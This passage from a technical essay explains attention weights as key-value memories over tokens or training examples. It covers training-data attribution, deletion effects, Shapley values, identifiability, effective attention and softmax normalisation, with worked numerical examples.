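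The highest single weights were often misleading. For one image of a 6, which the network classified correctly, some images of a 0 scored at least as high as the best-matching 6s. One particular 0 was repeatedly among the top three matches in different settings, presumably because it overlaps with many other digits. The researchers therefore added up the weights for each class of training image (using absolute values in the first layer, where scores can be negative) and checked which class had the largest sum.

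| Layer | Model right: largest sum matches its output | Model wrong: largest sum matches its output | Model wrong: largest sum matches the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

When the network is wrong, the largest sum agrees with the network's answer far more often than with the truth, but this is not good evidence that the attention weights reveal what the network used. The first layer's keys and queries are pixel values, so its attention weights do not depend on anything the network learned. A network with random matrices would have the same first-layer attention weights if it saw the same images. The 75.1% measures how often overlap between images points to the right digit. Overlap also explains the 49.5%, because a 4 that looks like a 9 overlaps with many 9s, and a network is also likely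 to call it a 9. Learned representations raise both figures by about ten percentage points by the third layer, but that layer's attention weights still measure similarity between inputs.

The sums leave out the error signals, and how much this matters depends on the layer. If the network trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an image's error signal in the last layer is the learning rate times the difference between the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) and the predicted probabilities. An image of a 6 pushes the output for 6 up and every other output down, so summing weights by class makes some sense in this layer. But the size of the push varies. If the network gave the right class a probability of 0.99 for one training image of a 6 and 0.1 for another, the second image pushes the output for 6 up 90 times as much at the same attention weight.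 In the hidden layers, an image's class doesn't determine the direction of its error signal.

Irie and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by the length of the error signal, but the plots showed no consistent trend. They suspect this is because the length discards the signs of the entries. Two error signals of equal length that point in opposite directions cancel in the output but add up in the plot. Because the test ignored direction, its null result is weak evidence against including the values.

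In another experiment, the network trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST together, with the ten digits and ten classes of clothing sharing the same ten outputs. Test accuracy was 97% on digits and 87% on clothing. For an ankle boot, which is class 9, the best matches in the first layer were mostly other boots, but the top three in the last layer included images of digits, one of them a 9. The network had apparently learned similar representations for unrelated pictures that required the same output. It also classified a sandal correctly, although a different class had the largest summed weight.

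The researchers also trained two small LSTM language models and looked up the training passages with the highest weights. One was trained on about two million words of Wikipedia. For the words "Her principal" in an article on a warship, the three best matches were "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary", all from articles about warships. A sentence with a similar structure about the singer Nina Simone was not among the top matches. The other model was trained on Aesop's fables, character by character. For a wolf running off "as fast as his legs would carry him", the matches included passages about a hare and a stork doing something "as fast as" they could. These examples are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often such matches occur, and the same passages would seem plausible if the weights measured only similarity of context.

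Storing the training inputs is also difficult for large models. Irie and colleagues estimate that the inputs to one self-attention layer of GPT-3 would take up 14 petabytes. If a training run is exactly repeatable, one can avoid storing them all by training the model twice and keeping only the largest attention weights from the second run.

### Whether a trained network forgets

Irie and colleagues remark that in the dual form "nothing is forgotten", because every update remains in the sum. To test this, they trained a network on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST, for 3,000 steps each. It reached 85% accuracy on clothing, but its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The drop occurred because digit images now also produced large weights on clothing images, even though the digit updates were all still in the sum. The network classified one clear image of a 1 as a 3, and in the last layer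 the largest summed weight belonged to class 3 of Fashion-MNIST, which is dresses.

Setting the attention weights of all clothing images to zero in every layer would restore the 97%. No experiment is needed to confirm this, because the remaining sum in each layer is exactly its matrix after step 3,000. But it requires the recorded pairs or a saved copy of the earlier matrices. For the 800-by-800 middle layer, the record of the digit phase alone contains about 614 million numbers, whereas the matrix has 640,000. A later update can also exactly cancel an earlier one, leaving the matrix as if neither had happened. The record therefore keeps everything, but "nothing is forgotten" is true of the trained network only in the sense that its matrix is the sum of that record.

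Gershman and colleagues compare the result to human memory, in which information may survive after access to it has been lost. If retrieval is the weak point, a better retrieval rule over the same examples should help, and Irie and colleagues suggested softmax. Schlegel and colleagues found that softmax needs a new learning rule, because every new key changes the weights on all the old ones, so the values that plain gradient descent would store no longer reliably reduce the loss. They derived one for a weighted form of softmax and used such layers in place of the feed-forward blocks of a small image transformer. After one pass over CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary version. The stored values also differ between the two models, so better retrieval may not explain the whole gain.

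### Subtracting an example and retraining without it

Masking the most recent updates restores an earlier network, but masking an early update does not produce the network that would have resulted without it. The later error signals depended on what the network had already learned. A layer with two inputs and one output is enough to show the difference. It starts at zero, trains on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.5, and sees two examples:

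- Example A has input (1, 0) and target 2. The layer outputs 0, so the error signal is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the matrix becomes (1, 0).
- Example B has input (1, 1) and target 2. The layer now outputs 1, so the error signal is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the matrix becomes (1.5, 0.5).

| Procedure | Matrix | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on A, then B | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Subtract B's update | (1, 0) | 1 |
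| Subtract A's update | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Retrain on B alone | (1, 1) | 1 |

Subtracting B's contribution gives the same result as never training on B, because B was the last example. Subtracting A's contribution lowers the output by 1, but retraining without A lowers it by only 0.5. Without A, the layer makes a larger error on B and learns more from it, which partly makes up for A's absence. The dual form correctly describes how the layer computes this output, with A contributing 1, but not what the output would have been without A.

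Deng and colleagues use a formula for the effect of removing an example from one step and replaying the rest of training. To first order, each later step multiplies the removed update by $I - \eta H$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at that step. In the example, $H$ for B is a matrix of ones, and the factor turns A's update from (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting this from (1.5, 0.5) gives (1, 1), the retrained matrix. The formula is exact here because the layer is linear and the loss is quadratic. A similar factor appears in the delta rule of the linear-attention models because gradient descent on squared error is the delta rule, with the target as the value.

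### From similarity to influence

Training-data attribution studies how much individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. TracIn, one of the simpler methods, shows what the attention weight leaves out. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It measures how much the loss on a test example fell each time training used a given training example. To first order, one step on the training example lowers the test loss by the learning rate times the dot product of the two examples' gradients.

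For a linear layer, this dot product splits into two factors. The update $e \otimes x$ changes the layer's output on a test input $x'$ by $(x \cdot x')\,e$. If $g'$ is the gradient of the test loss with respect to that output, the loss falls by approximately

$$(x \cdot x')\,(-g' \cdot e) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,(x \cdot x')\,(e \cdot e')$$

where $e' = -\eta g'$ is the error signal that the test example would have produced. The first factor is the attention weight, computed with the network as it was at that step. The second measures whether the two examples call for the same correction. For a whole network, one adds up this product over all the layers.

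A training example with a large attention weight can therefore have any influence on the test loss. If the network had already learned the example, $e$ is near zero and so is the influence. If the example is a 7 mislabelled as a 1, and the test image is a similar 7, the inputs match but the corrections conflict, so the update raises the test loss. Garima and colleagues call examples that raise the test loss opponents and those that lower it proponents. On MNIST, the opponents that TracIn found looked very similar to the test images, as the formula predicts when the inputs match closely but the errors conflict.

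Their main experiment depends on the second factor, the error. They gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 a wrong label, trained a network and ranked the training images by their influence on their own loss, using only the last layer. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, while two competing methods placed fewer than half there. In a linear layer, an example's influence on itself is its squared input length times its squared error length, divided by $\eta$. The attention weight includes only the input length, which has little to do with whether the label is right.

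The first-order estimate is accurate for single steps. On MNIST, its correlation with the actual change in test loss was 0.978. Over a whole run, TracIn is usually computed from a few saved copies of the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may reduce its accuracy. Even a perfect version would not predict the effect of retraining without an example, since it counts only the loss reduction at the steps that used the example and ignores how later steps would have adapted. Garima and colleagues defend this choice because, if the training data contain two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing even though the two together matter a great deal.

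More recent methods track the effect of a change through the rest of training. Deng and colleagues compared two of them with the actual result of dropping an example from one step and replaying the run. The first method assumes plain gradient descent, and they used an efficient version that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. The second is Deng and colleagues' own method, which accounts for AdamW. All the models were trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

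| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network on MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helps in every case, but at high learning rates even the better method ranks examples poorly. Its error also grows with the number of training steps after the change, so its estimates are more reliable for examples seen late in training than for early ones. The largest model in the comparison had only about a billion parameters.

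Researchers disagree about how well similarity serves as a proxy for influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a search formula based on shared words, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Those benchmarks test whether a method finds the training texts that state a given fact, which favours similarity. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that the aim is causal influence, not overlap in wording, and checks its results by retraining models without the selected examples. This is the rigorous test, but *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that retraining large models takes so much compute that researchers often rely on downstream tasks instead. The attention weights of the dual form have not been tested by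 retraining. Irie and colleagues only compared them with the network's outputs.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Another line of work also describes trained layers as key-value memories, but its keys and values are learned parameters rather than training examples. In a transformer, each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward block, which has two linear layers with a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treat each row of the first layer's weight matrix as a key and the matching vector in the second layer's matrix as its value. The number of key-value pairs doesn't depend on the amount of training text. The 16-layer model in the study had 4,096 pairs per layer.

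To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers ran the training text through the trained model and collected the 25 highest-scoring passages for each of 160 keys. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers these were often shared last words, and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value favoured most was the next word of its key's highest-scoring passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the two words almost never matched. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

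The two descriptions are compatible because the dual form also applies to the matrix of keys. Under plain gradient descent, each of Geva and colleagues' keys is its initial value plus a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by one entry of that input's error signal. A passage that strongly activates a key after training may not have shaped that key. The key may already have matched the passage when it appeared in training, and the error was close to zero, or the passage may never have been in the training data.

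## What it means for a stored input to contribute

Whether a stored input is a token or a training example, its attention weight $a_j$ is only one factor in what it adds to the output. What it adds is the weight times the value, a vector called the **additive term** of stored input $j$:

$$c_j = a_j v_j$$

The length of this vector, $\|c_j\|$, reduces it to a single number. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes this length as a measure of attention because the weight leaves out the vector it multiplies. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 gives a term of length 2, twice as long as the term from a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. In a transformer, the value to use is $W_O v_j$, since the output projection can stretch or shrink $v_j$.

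Length ignores direction, so it cannot show whether a term adds to the output or cancels other terms. The **signed share** takes direction into account. It is the dot product of the additive term with the output $y$, divided by the output's squared length:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{c_j \cdot y}{y \cdot y}$$

The shares sum to one because the additive terms sum to $y$. A share can be negative, and shares can become very large when the terms nearly cancel: terms of (10, 0) and (−9, 0) have shares of 10 and −9. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split the signed share into three factors:

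$$\text{share}_j = a_j \times \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|y\|} \times \cos(v_j, y)$$

The cosine is 1 if the value points in the same direction as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way.

The **deletion effect** compares two computations. Someone removes the stored input, runs the layer again with the same query and the same other stored inputs, and subtracts the new output from the old one. In the running example, the output for the query (2, 1) is (1, 5), and the measures come out as follows:

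| Stored input | Attention weight | Additive term | Length of term | Signed share | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.154 | (−3, 5) |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.385 | (1, 3) |
| 3 | 3 | (−3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.462 | (4, 2) |

Stored input 1 has twice the weight of stored input 2 but less than half its share. Their values are equally long, so the reversal comes entirely from their directions. Stored input 1's value, (2, 0), is almost at right angles to the output, with a cosine of 0.20, while stored input 2's value, (0, 2), is closely aligned with it, with a cosine of 0.98. The lengths of the three terms add up to 10.2, about twice the output's length of 5.1, because the terms partly cancel.

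### Removing a stored input

In the table, subtracting each "output without it" from (1, 5) gives the additive term. This holds for unnormalised attention in general. Writing $y_{-j}$ for the output without stored input $j$,

$$y - y_{-j} = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\,v_i - \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot q)\,v_i = (k_j \cdot q)\,v_j = c_j$$

The other terms cancel because each weight depends only on the query and its own key, so removing one stored input leaves the other weights unchanged. In the equivalent linear layer, removing the input subtracts the outer product $v_j \otimes k_j$ from the matrix. The equality does not hold under softmax, because the weights share a common divisor that changes when an input is removed.

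A delta-rule layer has two exact descriptions, one using the original values and one using corrections, and the deletion effect does not always match the same one. With the write strengths used earlier, stored input 2 has a deletion effect of (0, −1), which matches the original value times its weight, −0.5 × (0, 2), but not the correction times the plain score, 1 × (0, 2). Stored input 3 has a deletion effect of (−4.5, −1.5), which matches the correction times the plain score but not the original value times its weight.

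Deleting a training example here means subtracting its recorded update, not retraining without it. The initial matrix also adds the term $W_0 q$, so the training examples' shares sum to one only when this term's share is included.

### The Shapley value

Deleting one item at a time can mislead when any one of several items is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a later component of the network responds only if the second entry of the layer's output is greater than 1, and the three additive terms supply 0, 2 and 3 to that entry. Removing any single stored input leaves the entry above 1, so none of them appears to matter, but removing both of the inputs that supply 2 and 3 stops the response.

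The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with such cases. It treats the stored inputs as players who join one at a time, and the payoff is some number computed from the players present. A player's Shapley value is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, whichever of stored inputs 2 and 3 joins first triggers the response, so each gets ½ and stored input 1 gets 0.

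*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) lists the properties that make this allocation attractive. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players with the same effect on every group get the same amount. The values sum to the total payoff, and if the payoffs of two games are added, each player's values are added too. The Shapley value is the only allocation with all these properties. Computing it exactly usually requires the payoff of every subset of players, so researchers estimate it from a random sample of orderings of the players.

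For unnormalised attention, Shapley values can be computed without sampling orders. If the payoff is one entry of the output, adding stored input $j$ changes it by the matching entry of $c_j$, regardless of which inputs are already present. The average over all orders is therefore that entry of $c_j$. This holds for every entry of the output, so the Shapley value of a stored input is its additive term. In the running example, stored input 1 adds 4 to the first entry of the output in all six orders.

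This contradicts Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's general claim that single-deletion effects can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Their proof separates the orders in which a player joins last from all the other orders. The first group contributes the deletion effect divided by the number of players, and they conclude that the two measures must differ if the other orders contribute anything. But when a player adds the same amount in every order, the other orders contribute the rest of the deletion effect. For stored input 1, the orders in which it joins last contribute 4/3 and the others 8/3, which add up to its deletion effect of 4. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also rely on such constant additions to prove that attention flows, a measure computed from the weights of several layers, are Shapley values. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found a different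 fault in that proof. A given set of attention weights can have many different maximal flows, so there is no single value to assign.

The choice of payoff matters even within unnormalised attention. If the payoff is the squared length of the output, it includes twice the dot product of every pair of additive terms, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two stored inputs. Stored input $j$ then gets $c_j \cdot y$, which is 4, 10 and 12 in the running example. Dividing by the total of 26 gives the signed shares. Single deletions instead give −8, 16 and 6, so removing stored input 1 makes the output longer even though its signed share is positive.

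The equivalence with a linear layer therefore supports treating a stored input's weight times its value as its contribution. The layer adds this product to its output, deleting the input removes it, and the input's Shapley value equals it. The weight alone would be the contribution in the same sense only if the payoff were the sum of the weights, which is what the layer would output if every stored value were 1.

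### Zero values, cancelling values and negative weights

A stored input can have a large weight and still contribute nothing. Suppose the value of stored input 3 in the running example is (0, 0) instead of (−1, 1). Its weight is still 3, the highest of any input, but its additive term is zero, and removing it does not change the output for any query.

Contributions are harder to judge when values cancel. Suppose the layer holds a fourth stored input with key (1, 1) and value (1, −1), the exact opposite of the value of stored input 3. Both inputs have a weight of 3, so their contributions cancel and the output is (4, 2). Their signed shares are −0.3 for stored input 3 and 0.3 for the new one. Removing either one alone changes the output considerably, while removing both has no effect. The additive terms describe all of this correctly because they are vectors and can be summed. The weights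 total 6 for the pair, although its net contribution is zero.

Negative weights occur only without softmax. For the query (1, −2), the weights are 1, −2 and −1 and the output is (3, −5).

| Stored input | Attention weight | Additive term | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0.176 |
| 2 | −2 | (0, −4) | 0.588 |
| 3 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0.235 |

All three shares are positive, and the only stored input with a positive weight has the smallest share. A negative weight reverses the value, and the reversed value may well point in the same direction as the output. It would be wrong to read either of the two negative weights here as opposition to the output.

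### The direction in which one reads the output

A contribution to a vector becomes a single number only when one chooses a direction $u$ in which to measure it. The contribution of stored input $j$ along $u$ is

$$u \cdot c_j = a_j\,(u \cdot v_j)$$

Each row of a later linear layer reads the output along one such direction. The ranking of the stored inputs depends heavily on which direction that is:

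| Direction | Stored input 1 | Stored input 2 | Stored input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 5) | 8 | 10 | 9 | 27 |

The weights of the three stored inputs are 2, 1 and 3 throughout. Each input comes first for at least one direction, including stored input 2, which has the lowest weight.

The signed share measures each term along the direction of the output, which is a sensible default when nobody knows what later layers use, but it can hide real effects. For the query (1, 0), stored inputs 1 and 3 both have a weight of 1 and the output is (1, 1). The additive term of stored input 3 is (−1, 1), at right angles to the output, so its share is zero even though removing it would change the output to (2, 0). For several heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone define one version that measures each term against its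 own head's output and another that uses the combined output of all heads. In the second version, the shares sum to one over all heads and tokens, so an interpreter can compare heads, which attention weights do not allow.

The weights do rank the contributions if $u \cdot v_j$ is the same positive number for every stored value. Each contribution is then that number times the weight, so the contributions are also proportional to the weights. Geometrically, the tips of the values lie on a line, or in higher dimensions a flat surface, at right angles to $u$. The running example has no such direction. If the third value were (−1, 3), all three values would have a dot product of 2 with (1, 1), and the contributions along that direction would be 4, 2 and 6, in proportion to the weights.

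When the components differ, ranking inputs by weight may still give the right order for a particular query, but this isn't guaranteed. A value with a component of 4 contributes more than a value with a component of 1 whenever its weight is more than a quarter of the other's. Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe the assumption behind heatmaps more strictly, as requiring all values to be equally long and to point almost exactly along the output. Equal components are enough, since a long value at an angle can have the same component as a shorter one that is well aligned. Their measurements on the language model Llama-3.1-8B show that lengths and alignments vary widely, so neither condition can be assumed.

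### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, raised an objection that applies even to someone who knows all the values. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they showed that the weights are not identifiable when a head has more stored inputs than its values have numbers. The values must then be linearly dependent, so some combination of them adds up to zero. In the running example,

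$$1\,(2,0) - 1\,(0,2) + 2\,(-1,1) = (0,0)$$

Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 2) to the weights therefore leaves the output unchanged. Subtracting it once from (2, 1, 3) gives (1, 2, 1), and these weights also return (1, 5):

$$1\,(2,0) + 2\,(0,2) + 1\,(-1,1) = (1,5)$$

The weights (3, 0, 5), which leave out stored input 2, and (0.5, 2.5, 0), which leave out stored input 3, produce the same weighted sum as (1, 2, 1). The objection also applies to weight times value. With the weights (1, 2, 1), the signed shares are 0.077, 0.769 and 0.154. Stored input 2 has by far the largest share, even though (3, 0, 5) produces the same sum without it.

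If there are $n$ stored inputs and each value has $d_v$ numbers, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v$ independent ways without changing the output. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes one of these ways. In the running example this leaves none, so the only weights that sum to one and return (1, 5) are −0.5, 3.5 and −2. Softmax could not produce these weights because two are negative.

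Softmax weights must be positive and sum to one, but this doesn't generally make the weights for a given output unique. If the weights can change without altering the output or their sum, a small enough change also keeps them all positive. Suppose four stored inputs have the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of (0, 0), and so do 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. A heatmap would highlight the first two stored inputs in one case and the last two in the other.

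Real models far exceed this threshold. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, each head's values have 64 numbers. For a text of 512 tokens, at least 447 independent changes to the attention weights preserve both a head's output and the sum of its weights. The case is more extreme when the stored inputs are training examples. The middle layer of the digit classifier that Irie and colleagues studied has 384,000 stored inputs with error signals of 800 numbers each, so at least 383,200 independent changes to the weights would leave the layer's output unchanged.

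### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. Their **effective attention** is the list of weights minus its component along every combination that makes the values cancel. In the running example, the only such combination is (1, −1, 2), and the weights (2, 1, 3) become (0.83, 2.17, 0.67). These also return (1, 5), and they have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that do. Stored input 2 now has the largest weight and stored input 3 the smallest, the reverse of their order under the attention weights.

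Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute effective attention for a real head. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent directions, to the matrix of values. Directions with a singular value of zero are the combinations that cancel, so they subtract the projection of each query's weights onto those directions. This is slow because each of the 144 heads in BERT's base version needs its own decomposition for every text. The resulting weights can be negative or greater than one.

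In BERT, effective attention differs considerably from the original weights. Brunner and colleagues found that the two are identical up to 64 tokens, as the theory requires, but become less correlated as texts get longer. In the middle layers, effective attention lacked the large weights on the marker that separates two passages. Sun and Marasović trained BERT on five language tasks and sorted its attention heatmaps by pattern. On a task that asks whether a passage answers a question, vertical stripes, which mostly come from such markers, made up 27.9% of the ordinary heatmaps and 5.1% of the effective ones. On film-review sentiment, the share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. They also found that the marker at the start of the text kept its weight, although Brunner and colleagues had seen that weight fade in a single example.

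Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention because it is the part that affects the output. Their comparison shows that the two kinds of heatmap differ, but not which one describes contributions better. Replacing one set of weights with the other cannot change the model's predictions, so we cannot choose between them by testing accuracy, but we can by using the deletion effect. For stored input 3 of the running example, the deletion effect is (−3, 3), which equals its attention weight times its value. Its effective weight times its value is (−0.67, 0.67). Effective attention depends only on the values and the output, so it discards what the keys and the query determined about each stored input.

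In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) introduce a later variant, "efficient attention", which is meant to keep the weights easier to read. They remove only changes that preserve the sum of the weights, so efficient attention still sums to one. They also claim to prove that it is never negative, but this is false in general. With single-number values of −1, 0 and 1 and softmax weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, efficient attention is 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. These weights sum to one and give the original output of −0.85.

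### Which weights the keys allow

One reply to the identifiability objection is that a head computes one definite set of weights from its query and keys, so an interpreter can read the weights inside the head instead of inferring them from the output. In the running example, the keys make the third weight the sum of the other two for every query, which allows (2, 1, 3) and rules out the alternatives, such as (1, 2, 1). More generally, if no two queries give the same output under the matrix $W$, the output determines the query, which together with the keys determines the weights.

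Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues developed this reply in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), without holding the keys fixed. They asked which alternative weights a head could produce with any queries and keys of the given size. For unnormalised attention, they proved that alternatives always exist when a text has more tokens than each value vector has entries. For example, with the keys (½, 0), (0, 2) and (½, 0), the query (2, 1) does produce the weights 1, 2 and 1.

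With softmax, the size of the keys limits which attention weights a head can produce. The scores of all queries with all keys form a table, and if keys have 64 numbers, at most 64 rows of this table can be linearly independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative sets of softmax weights using the method Brunner and colleagues had described. All of them would have required a table with more than 64 linearly independent rows, so the head could not have produced them. This weakens the original argument but doesn't refute it, because the researchers drew the alternatives at random, and a deliberate search might find some that the head can produce.

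They also showed that a designer can avoid the problem by giving the value vectors at least as many dimensions as the longest text has tokens. With 512-dimensional values, a head's weights remained identifiable up to about 380 tokens. Beyond that, some of the learned values were linearly dependent, even below 512 tokens. The larger values added parameters to the model but did not reduce accuracy on ten classification tasks. Even when the weights are unique, they are not contributions, because two linearly independent values can differ in magnitude by a factor of a hundred and a heatmap of their weights would not show it.

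Part of the objection still holds for the rest of the network. Later layers receive only the head's output, so they would behave identically if the head had produced the same vector with other weights. Naim and Asher point out that this undermines any explanation of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different", a claim that researchers have tested by constructing adversarial weights. The additive terms still correctly describe how the head built its output from these stored inputs, and deleting a stored input still has the effect that its term predicts. But the terms describe a step inside the head, and a later layer that reads the output along $u$ responds only to the total, $u \cdot y$.

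## What softmax normalisation keeps and what it breaks

Once a softmax head has computed its weights, its output is still a sum of terms, and the signed shares still sum to one. In the running example, without scaling, the scores 2, 1 and 3 have the exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum, 30.19, gives the weights.

| Stored input | Score | Softmax weight | Additive term | Signed share |
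|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.245 | (0.489, 0) | −0.115 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.090 | (0, 0.180) | 0.204 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.665 | (−0.665, 0.665) | 0.911 |

With softmax, the output is (−0.176, 0.845) instead of (1, 5). Stored input 1 has the second largest weight but a negative share, because the first entry is positive in its value but negative in the output. A stored input can therefore have a negative share even though softmax makes every weight positive.

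With softmax, the head's output is no longer a matrix times the query. A linear layer returns zero for the query (0, 0), whereas a softmax head returns the plain average of the values, here (0.333, 1). Doubling the query (2, 1) to (4, 2) changes the softmax weights to 0.117, 0.016 and 0.867 and the output to (−0.632, 0.899). A linear layer would have doubled the old output to (−0.352, 1.691). Since softmax weights are positive and sum to one, the output is always a weighted average of the values, so it lies within the triangle whose corners are the three values, however long the query is.

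### How each weight depends on the other keys

Under softmax, only the ratio between two weights is independent of the other stored inputs:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = \exp(s_i - s_j)$$

Stored input 3 scores one point more than stored input 1, so softmax gives it 2.72 times as much weight, whatever else the layer holds. But the size of each weight depends on all the keys.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. Scores of 12, 11 and 13 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 3, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −7. Unnormalised attention would return (11, 35) for the first set of scores. A softmax weight of 0.665 may therefore belong to a key that matches the query closely, or to one that matches it badly while the others match it even worse. An interpreter has to look at the scores to know how well a token matched.

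Storing an input twice reduces the weights of the others. If the layer holds two copies of stored input 1, each copy has a weight of 0.197, and the weights of stored inputs 2 and 3 fall to 0.072 and 0.534. The first entry of the output changes from −0.176 to 0.252. Without softmax, the second copy would add (4, 0) to the output and leave the other weights unchanged. Each copy looks less important than the single original did, although the two together have a weight of 0.393. Repeating a whole text stores every input twice. In a softmax head without position information, this halves all the weights and leaves the output unchanged.

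A query at right angles to every key produces scores of zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. The head then returns the average of the values, whereas unnormalised attention returns the zero vector. In the running example only the query (0, 0) is at right angles to every key, but with keys of 64 numbers and fewer than 64 tokens there are always nonzero queries that are too. A softmax head can't shrink its output by lowering all its weights, which is one of the explanations for attention sinks, tokens that receive a large weight almost regardless of their content.

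### Removing a stored input

When someone deletes a stored input from a softmax head, its exponential disappears from the divisor and all the other weights grow. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials. Without stored input $j$ the sum is $Z - \exp(s_j)$, which equals $Z(1 - a_j)$, so each remaining weight becomes

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_j}$$

The new output is what remains of the old sum, divided by the same number:

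$$y_{-j} = \frac{y - a_j v_j}{1 - a_j}$$

Subtracting the old output gives the movement that the deletion causes:

$$y_{-j} - y = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(y - v_j)$$

The deletion effect, the old output minus the new one, is the same vector with its sign reversed. For stored input 3, the factor is 0.665/0.335 = 1.987 and $y - v_3$ is (0.824, −0.155), so deleting it moves the output by (1.638, −0.307). Rerunning the layer with only the first two inputs confirms this. Their weights become 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is (1.462, 0.538).

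Subtracting the additive term instead leaves (0.489, 0.180), a sum whose weights add up to only 0.335. This vector has the right direction but only about a third of the right length, because subtraction does not redistribute stored input 3's weight to the other two.

*CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives the length of this change and uses it to decide which tokens to drop from a language model's key-value cache when memory runs short. One theorem in the paper has the wrong divisor for the new weights, but its proof has the right one. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) multiplies the change by the head's output projection before measuring its length.

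The formula contains the difference between an input's value and the output, so removing an input whose value equals the output has no effect, whatever its weight. Suppose stored input 3 had the value (1.462, 0.538), which is the weighted average of the other two values. The output would also be (1.462, 0.538). Stored input 3 would have a weight of 0.665 and a signed share of 0.665, but removing it would leave the output unchanged, because softmax would redistribute its weight to the other two inputs, whose weighted average is the same vector.

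Conversely, an input whose value is zero has no effect in unnormalised attention, but under softmax it still reduces the other inputs' weights. If the third value were (0, 0), the output would be (0.489, 0.180), and deleting that input would make the output three times as long.

Another weakness of additive terms under softmax is that they depend partly on where the network adds a constant. A value bias of (1, 0) moves the output by (1, 0) for every query, and a later bias can undo it. The additive term of stored input 3 would then change from (−0.665, 0.665) to (0, 0.665), although the network could behave exactly as before. Deletion effects would stay the same, because the shift cancels in $y - v_j$. In unnormalised attention, the same shift would change the output by an amount that depends on the query, so a constant bias could not undo it.

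The additive term still correctly describes the sum. If one input's value is set to zero after the weights are computed with all inputs present, the output changes by exactly that input's additive term. Deleting the token's key and value together has the same effect only when there is no normalisation.

### Removing several inputs, and the Shapley value

For a set $J$ of stored inputs whose weights add up to $P_J$, Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the corresponding formula:

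$$y_{-J} - y = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} a_i\,(y - v_i)}{1 - P_J}$$

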